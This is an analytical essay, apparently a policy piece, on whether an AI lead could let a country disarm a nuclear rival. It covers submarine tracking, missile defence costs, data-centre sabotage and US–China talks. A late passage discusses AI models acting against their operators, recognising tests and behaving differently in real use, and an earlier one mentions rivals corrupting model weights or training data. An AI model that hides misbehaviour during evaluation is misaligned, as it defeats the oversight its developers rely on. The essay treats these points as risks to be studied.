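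However, the countermeasures are also quick. The follower could hang nets over roads, build decoy trucks, drive the real ones faster or have crews use their radios less. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald modelled a search using several kinds of sensor, including radar satellites, and found that simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep mobile missiles survivable today. A follower a few months behind could also run its own AI on its own satellite images and move any launcher the AI found. Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI may help deception more than detection, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

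Pimpale argues that an attacker could avoid this problem by striking without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons. The attacker would then have to find only a handful of submarines at sea.

### Can submarines stay hidden?

In an example from Pruet and colleagues, undersea research speeds up tenfold from 2030 and overtakes the Columbia-class submarines before the last one has sailed. A navy can give a submarine new software and decoys or change where it patrols, but it can't easily replace a hull and engines built to last for decades. Generous and colleagues warn that such long timescales might make it impossible to stay ahead of an adversary. They aren't sure that any credible modification would protect today's systems against the weaknesses AI might find.

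The danger in this example comes more from fast science than from the lead. At that pace, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress. After a few years, the follower would understand most of the ways to find its own submarines, and would learn the rest within six months. In those same six months, the leader would have to build sensors that used its extra five years of knowledge and spread them across an ocean.

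Pimpale relies on known methods for detecting submarines. In some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a surface wake that radar satellites can detect. In clear weather, laser satellites might find even a stationary submarine at depths down to about 200 metres. Satellites would detect each submarine only now and then, so underwater drones would have to follow it. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar network in 2028, but underwater drones still have trouble operating autonomously.

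Specialists in submarine warfare are much more doubtful. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. The ocean is noisy, and a defender can add jamming and false signals at every stage of the search. He also thinks new sensors will help the side hiding submarines sooner than the side searching for them. China and Russia keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, where they can install sensors and mines and send aircraft against American submarines searching for them. An attacker would have to maintain its own sensors in those waters.

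Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that, of the proposed methods, only using AI to interpret passive sonar data can improve submarine detection, and that the improvement is gradual. This contradicts Pimpale's hopes for satellites. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

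Forecasts measured in decades would be less reassuring if research became much faster. At ten times the ordinary pace, Stefanick's 20 years of progress would take two. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which covers the period to the 2050s, says in its subtitle that the task of hiding missile submarines "may be insuperable." If research accelerated tenfold now, the science of the mid-2050s could arrive within about three years. But faster research wouldn't make the ocean quieter or smaller, and the side hunting submarines would still have to build and place its sensors.

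### The price of stopping a missile

Pimpale's argument depends most on missile defence, because it would let an attacker leave a few enemy weapons intact and still avoid disaster. He uses the cost-exchange ratio to explain why this is difficult. The ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on a weapon. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence spends ten dollars for every dollar the other side spends and loses the competition. If AI reduced the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defence would spend only ten cents per dollar.

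That is a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale's general estimate for military hardware is tenfold, which would make the interceptor cost $1 million, the same as the missile. With the three- to fivefold saving that seemed easier to defend from two rocket companies' accounts, the interceptor would cost $2 million to $3.3 million, still more than the missile.

Assuming one interceptor per missile is also optimistic. The United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55 percent. If each had an independent chance of success, the United States would need to fire six for a 99 percent chance of stopping one warhead, so it could defend that well against only seven warheads. Six interceptors would still cost less than the missile at $100,000 each, but six times as much at $1 million each. Better AI would presumably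 improve their accuracy, but the follower could add cheap decoys.

Pimpale's example also keeps the follower's missile at $1 million, because he assumes the follower doesn't have the AI to make it cheaper. A follower a few months behind would soon have that AI. If the costs of building and stopping a missile fell by the same factor, stopping one would still cost ten times as much as building one. The ratio reverses only if the leader can make weapons much more cheaply for years while the follower can't.

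The leader would also need time to build the system. In the longer study, Pimpale proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, since most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. At $100,000 each, they would cost $10 billion, which a great power could easily afford. But SpaceX took more than six years to launch its first 10,000 Starlink satellites, and the interceptors would also have to work together against a real attack. The follower could watch from the ground as the network grew.

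### Three warheads out of 300

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear warheads and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one. The table shows how many would survive on average, and the chance that none would.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 30 | Almost zero |
| 99 percent | 3 | 5 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.3 | 74 percent |
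| 99.99 percent | 0.03 | 97 percent |

Destroying 99 percent of 300 warheads would be an extraordinary military achievement, but the attacker would probably still face the loss of several cities. Three hundred is also a low number. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, put China's arsenal at about 350 deliverable warheads and expected it to reach about 700 within a few years. The Pentagon projected at least 1,500 by 2035, about when Pimpale thinks a disarming strike might become possible. If a strike destroyed 99 percent of 1,500 warheads, 15 would survive.

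In reality, many warheads share a submarine, so they would survive or be destroyed together. If a country had three submarines at sea and the attacker had a 90 percent chance of sinking each, the attacker would have a 73 percent chance of sinking all three, which is much better than the table suggests. But missing one submarine could leave dozens of warheads, or as many as 200 by Winter-Levy's figure for the largest loads.

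Missile defence could stop some of the warheads that survive a first strike. If three survived, the United States could fire 14 of its current interceptors at each and would probably stop them all. If each warhead came with ten convincing decoys, the interceptors would have to cover 33 objects, and about one warhead would get through on average. If a first strike were 90 percent effective and left 30 warheads, about ten would get through even without decoys. China and Russia have few such defences, so either would need an even more effective first strike.

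Surviving weapons deter only if someone can fire them, and an attacker might try to kill the leaders or cut their communications. Pimpale thinks this would delay retaliation rather than prevent it, and estimates killing the leadership would gain the attacker about ten minutes. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear attack destroys the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Cold War system meant to make retaliation possible after the leadership is dead. Hacking is therefore more useful for delaying retaliation by a few minutes during a strike than as a substitute for the strike.

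As with a large cyberattack, the attacker couldn't rehearse the whole plan on the real targets. Even trying to rehearse this one could look like the start of a nuclear strike. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. The president would have to believe that the AI had identified every decoy, and risk their own country's cities on that belief.

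American strategists disagree about whether a disarming strike must be perfect to be useful. Many academics think a strike that leaves even a tenth of a large arsenal is pointless, because the retaliation would still be devastating. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a real difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If they are right, a country with a lead in AI could gain some bargaining power from an imperfect ability to disarm its rival. But that would fall far short of being able to defeat the rival with acceptable losses.

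In the 1980s, the United States may have come fairly close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union with a nuclear first strike, though it didn't try. According to Pimpale, it could track almost all Soviet missile submarines, and a secret 1983 study found that the new MX missile might, on generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was better at tracking submarines than people commonly acknowledge, but he doesn't think a fully successful first strike was ever possible.

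### How long a lead would be enough?

With a lead of months, an attacker would have to use the missiles, submarines and satellites it already had. AI could search old data for mobile launchers, look for flaws in warning systems and plan a surprise attack better than any human staff. But Pimpale thinks such an attack would take several months to coordinate across the air force and navy, and that moving submarines and preparing bombers might alert the rival. If alerted, the rival would move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons and send more submarines to sea. A lead of six months could run out before the attack was ready. At most, a lead that short could plausibly make an attack on Russia or China better informed, but the attack would still be a gamble.

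Winter-Levy and Lalwani take a very fast takeoff more seriously. They think the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than the other side can adapt. A sudden advance, they argue, could open a "window of vulnerability" before the follower had moved its launchers or repaired its networks. This is the best argument that a lead of months could cancel a deterrent. But the leader's own armed forces would also have to adapt within that window, and would have to trust a system that was only weeks old.

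A lead of two or three years is more dangerous than a lead of months. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could develop a disarming capability in two to five years. He gives no figure for a sufficient lead, but says a smaller one would make the task harder. Even his fastest estimate would use up a two-year lead. Major American weapons programmes now take about eleven years, and a disarming strike would need several new systems to work together on the same day. A leader that built at wartime speed might still get better submarine tracking and a partial missile shield, which would reduce the damage it could expect from retaliation, but probably not to a level its government would accept.

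A lead of ten years would allow time to build the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors and to train people to use them. The follower couldn't reduce its own costs in the same way, so Pimpale's reversal of the cost-exchange ratio would become plausible. If research also ran at ten times the ordinary pace, the leader would be a century ahead, and forecasts about today's sensors would be a poor guide to what it could find. The follower would still have some options that don't depend on missiles. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory in advance, or copy Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing to carry a warhead thousands of miles underwater, out of reach of interceptors in orbit.

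## What would the rival do while it fell behind?

Pimpale estimates that a country far enough ahead in AI could become able, in two to five years, to disarm a nuclear rival. For most of that time the rival would still have its weapons, its spies and a rough idea of what was happening.

Aschenbrenner expects China to build data centres quickly, steal American algorithms and perhaps run an intelligence explosion of its own with fewer precautions. He also expects violence, and writes in the chapter of Situational Awareness on the government's AI project that the United States must protect its data centres against "sabotage, or outright attack". Whoever runs the project will also have to "fend off all-out attacks by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. He explains in a footnote to the chapter on military dominance that the countries that are behind will have only a limited time to disable the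 leader's computers before it builds something like an impenetrable missile defence.

So his argument allows for a Chinese response, but it holds only if China's attacks fail and its nuclear forces adapt too slowly. He offers little evidence for either.

His main answer to the risk of a desperate attack is a deal. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on its own AI. But China would receive this offer when it knew it was losing and could still do a lot of damage. It would also have to trust a promise from a country that would soon be strong enough to break it. The political scientist James Fearon described this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), arguing that a declining country may prefer to fight now because its rival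 can't guarantee how it will behave once it is stronger.

### What can a rival do in a few months?

Building more warheads is slow and does little to offset a big improvement in the attacker's weapons. If a strike destroys 99 percent of 300 warheads, three survive on average. If AI raised the share destroyed to 99.9 percent, the rival would need 3,000 warheads to have three left. The Pentagon doesn't expect China to have even half that many until 2035.

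China could disperse its existing launchers and submarines in days. Keeping them dispersed for months would wear out crews and engines, but the lead itself might last only months.

A rival could also adopt launch on warning, so that its missiles leave before the enemy's warheads land. The Pentagon has reported that China is moving part of its force in this direction. A country that already has the radars and satellites mainly needs new orders and training. The danger is that a false alarm could trigger a launch. In November 1979, American officers saw what looked like a full Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live warning system. They checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles. A government that expected its rival's AI to hack those sensors would be much less reassured by such a check. The leader could end up in more danger than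 before if its lead pushed the rival towards launch on warning.

A blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would stop new chips from reaching the leader. But the leader would keep the chips it already had, so a blockade would do little to change a contest that lasted only months.

Attacks on data centres would take effect sooner. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report, states that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the report also found that an attack on the right component could shut down a data centre for months or longer. Many critical components come mostly or only from China, and many have waiting lists of several years. Iran has already threatened to strike American AI data centres in the Middle East because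 of AI's role in choosing targets in Iran, according to a WIRED report cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) turns the threat of sabotage into a theory of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let another become the only owner of superintelligence. Every country would be in danger if the leader lost control of its AI, and rivals would be at the leader's mercy if it kept control. Rivals would therefore disable the project, and a government that understood this would not start one.

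They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers.

In their account, a rival would start with espionage, for example by breaking into AI researchers' phones and messages. It might then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the leading company's model weights or training data, or to make its chips fail more often. The company might blame bad luck, since training runs are unpredictable. If secret methods failed, the rival could openly hack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

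A leader might try to protect its computers by putting them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult, and the rival could sabotage the site during construction. Building it would take several times longer than six months, so a country with a six-month lead would lose that lead before the site opened.

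*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a standoff in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects is unlikely to stay peaceful without help. It recommends that governments explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a larger war. It also recommends building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. AI systems might do the inspecting and, to protect the owner's secrets, report only whether a site was creating a dangerous new model.

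### Would the rival know what to attack, and when?

Satellites can find a very large data centre, but they can't show what its computers are doing. Pruet and colleagues warn that discoveries made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible to detect from outside. The most important training runs may not stand out by size either. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, which a site the size of Huawei's at Horinger could do in about five weeks at typical efficiency. The United States has many sites that could host such a run, so China would need spies inside the companies to know which site mattered.

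It is also hard to say what should trigger an attack. AI research advances in many small steps rather than through a single event that instruments can detect, such as a nuclear test. Nobody has a good argument for what share of OpenAI's research tasks its agents would have to complete unaided before Beijing should sabotage the company, let alone fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting such thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems", which have no clear boundaries or permanent solutions.

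Even good intelligence might not be enough, because American computing power is spread over many places. The United States has seven times as much as China, so China would have to disable about 86 percent of American computing power to make the two countries equal. Companies can keep copies of their models elsewhere, so if a building were destroyed they would lose chips and time but not the model. The United States could also retaliate. If each side destroyed the same number of the other's chips, China would run out long before the United States.

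A rival that is six months behind only has to sabotage the leader enough to delay it by about six months, and destroying a few of the leader's best sites at the wrong moment might do that. A shorter lead takes less damage to cancel, so sabotage is a more serious problem for the claim that a lead of months would be decisive than for the same claim about a lead of years.

MAIM is also less stable than nuclear deterrence because the rival has to strike first, on uncertain evidence about a research project. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait until it is sure that one has happened. The theory gives good reasons to expect sabotage, but much weaker reasons to expect the threat of sabotage to keep everyone from racing.

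### "The Manhattan Trap"

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs behind an American race to superintelligence also give rivals a reason to start a war. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If they are right, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack before it was finished.

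Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race without seriously risking a great-power war, and they find problems with all of them. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its progress, but a project needing so much electricity, equipment and staff is hard to hide. Or China might hold back from war because it expected to win the race, but the race would then have to be very close, with no time to spare for safety.

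Without the security measures that Aschenbrenner wants, Chinese spies might steal the research and erase the American lead. But if the measures work, force may be the only way left for China to avoid falling behind, so better security could make an attack more likely.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the losing side regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is modest evidence, because players in a war game risk nothing and real governments have usually been more careful.

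They also think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same.

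This result depends on racing alone being worth only 2 points. If it were worth 12, each country would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman give it a low value because the winner might provoke a war, lose control of its AI, or see a few people use it to seize power at home. Aschenbrenner's argument requires the winner to keep control of its AI, which removes one of those dangers and makes racing alone worth more. The danger of war remains, and it is greatest if he is right about how powerful superintelligence would be.

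### Gradual and abrupt progress

Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, consider two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly level. The follower can try to cripple the leader's AI programme or wait.

If AI improves gradually as countries spend more on it, the rival has little reason to attack, because an attack would bring serious losses and it could tolerate the results of waiting. If AI's capabilities jump suddenly, waiting could be worse for the rival than war. Pruet and colleagues add that a country is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond in other ways.

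They also mention an intermediate case, "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few narrow fields, such as hacking. The rival might then have a less drastic option than attacking, such as disconnecting its most important networks instead of launching its missiles.

Katzke and Futerman point out that a gradual lead is visible long before it becomes decisive, so the rival has years to steal the technology or interfere. If the lead is abrupt, the rival has a much stronger reason to act but perhaps only weeks to notice it.

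A lead of months could be decisive only if progress were abrupt, which is also when the rival would have the most reason to attack. If progress were slower, a lead of several years might be decisive, but the rival would have that time to hide its missiles, build new ones and copy the leader's work.

### When would an attack be worth it?

In a simple model, the follower either waits or attacks. Let p be the chance that the leader will dominate the follower if nobody stops it, and D the loss that the follower would then suffer. An attack brings the follower a loss of C whether or not it succeeds, and has a chance q of removing the danger. The follower's expected loss is p × D if it waits and C + (1 − q) × p × D if it attacks, since the danger remains if the attack fails. Attacking is better when q × p × D is greater than C.

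Suppose the follower would lose 100 units of value if it were dominated and 30 if it attacked, and an attack had an even chance of preventing domination. The follower should attack once it thinks the chance of being dominated if it doesn't attack is above 0.6. The table shows how this threshold changes under other assumptions. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Action | Chance it works (q) | Cost (C) | Worth it if p is above |
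|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike | 0.5 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Missile strike with excellent intelligence | 0.8 | 30 | 0.375 |
| Missile strike with poor intelligence | 0.25 | 30 | Never |
| Missile strike that risks severe retaliation | 0.5 | 60 | Never |
| Secret sabotage | 0.2 | 5 | 0.25 |

A rival would need much less fear to justify secret sabotage than a missile strike, even though sabotage usually fails. The leading side should therefore expect sabotage first, probably long before anyone is sure that an intelligence explosion has begun.

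These probabilities also change over time. At first, the follower might put its chance of being dominated at 0.3 and an attack's chance of working at 0.6. Multiplying them gives 0.18, but the missile strike is worthwhile only if the product exceeds 0.3. Three months later, the figures might be 0.7 and 0.5, which give 0.35, so the follower should attack. After another three months, the follower might put its chance of being dominated at 0.9, but the leader has improved its defences and an attack's chance of working is only 0.3. The product is now 0.27, so an attack is no longer worthwhile. A follower that waits until it is certain of losing may therefore wait too long, and the leader can't know in advance whether it will.

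The model leaves out a lot, including the possibility that a failed attack would make the leader more determined to dominate the attacker. It also treats the attack as a single decision. Most importantly, p is the follower's own guess, which may be badly wrong.

### Why countries have held back

The United States twice considered using force to stop a rival from acquiring or strengthening a nuclear arsenal, and both times decided against it.

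Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union while its arsenal was small. In September 1950, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bomb sites in a week if he got the order. NSC-68, a government strategy paper, had rejected preventive war that spring, arguing that most Americans would find it unacceptable. It also argued that an atomic attack probably wouldn't make Moscow surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether it was right to wait, but his administration had formally rejected preventive war by early 1955.

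China was a much weaker target. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet Union might help to stop the Chinese nuclear programme, possibly by force, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who told this story from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), found that American intelligence had also misjudged the programme. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium, so an attack on the plutonium sites might have missed the uranium production that the bomb depended on.

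In the model's terms, American leaders doubted that an attack would work, expected it to do them serious harm, and thought they could accept the result of waiting. A follower in AI would have similar doubts about finding the right targets, and it would have to fear nuclear retaliation even if it used only conventional missiles.

But the United States was the stronger side in both cases and could deter its rivals with a larger arsenal. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent altogether would have much more to fear from waiting. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a more worrying precedent. Japan attacked a much stronger country partly because an American oil embargo and naval building programme meant its own position would only get worse, even though several of its leaders doubted they could win a long war.

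Countries have also bombed nuclear programmes when the target couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025. Even a nuclear arsenal doesn't always prevent a limited attack. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia in trucks to damage nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia didn't respond with a nuclear strike. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, while a Chinese attack would start one.

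### Would the leader know it was winning, and act?

The leader may also have only a few months to make its decisions, and measuring its own progress could use up a good part of that time. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out almost four months after the July date, which is longer than the current lead in released models. A government in a crisis would work faster, but it would have the same kind of evidence. In a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its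 own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The leader would have to judge these abilities in its rival's secret models, with much less information.

A country that knew it was ahead would still need good reasons to trust its AI systems, even safe ones, before using them to plan an attack on a nuclear power. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their operators' wishes. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Their best guess was that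 the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The leader would lose this reassurance when it needed it most, because an AI able to find every Chinese submarine would no longer have limited abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related weaknesses in its own analysis: a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it gets larger, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well in every exercise might therefore behave differently in a real war.

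The leader might hope to win by threats instead. But a secret way to track China's submarines won't frighten Beijing until Beijing learns about it, and then Beijing can start looking for a countermeasure. Pruet and colleagues say it is difficult to know when revealing a secret capability makes the world more stable. A leader six months ahead might have only one secret weapon, while a leader ten years ahead could reveal one and keep several others secret.

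The leader would also have to be willing to act. The United States never used its atomic monopoly to force the Soviet Union to give up its programme. Aschenbrenner expects that during the intelligence explosion, American officials will have to choose whether to delay the next training run by three months for safety or race a China that has stolen their model. If they find that decision as painful as he suggests, they are unlikely to find it easier to start a war that could destroy American cities.

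### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China have started to bargain while the lead is still short. At a White House summit on September 24, President Xi called for AI safeguards, while President Trump resisted limits (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

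Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. The two leaders still disagreed about international rules, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates.

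The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how it would work.

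If both countries kept to that agreement, the leader would give up some of the speed that AI could bring to a war. The incident channel might be more useful, because if a data centre failed at a tense moment, the two governments could at least discuss whether it was sabotage. But nothing they have announced limits how fast either country can improve its AI, or lets one inspect the other's projects. China still has to guess how far behind it is, and the new chip rule gives it a reason to expect to fall further behind.

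Aschenbrenner called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because the temptation to break it and race ahead would be too strong. The autumn talks haven't proved him wrong, since they produced nothing close to a treaty. But they show that China is willing to negotiate long before it is clear that the United States will win. He had proposed waiting until that was clear before making an offer.

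### Do essays about the race make it more likely?

Katzke and Futerman think people who call for a race give China and Russia "clear reason to be worried". Their example is Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991". Many Americans see the Soviet collapse that year as a peaceful victory, but China's leaders have spent three decades studying it so that their own party avoids the same fate.

The essays may also have influenced Washington. In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The timing doesn't prove that he caused the recommendation, but *America's Superintelligence Project* credits him with bringing the idea into the mainstream.

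Aschenbrenner replies that he is mainly describing what will happen, regardless of what anyone wants. He expects both governments to take AI seriously once they see what it can do and how much money it makes. He has a point, because China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, long before he wrote about the subject.

But a rival acts on the danger it thinks it faces. In the model's first example, China attacks if it puts the chance of American domination above 0.6. If American essays and speeches persuaded China that the chance was 0.65 rather than 0.5, it would attack, even if the real chance was 0.05.
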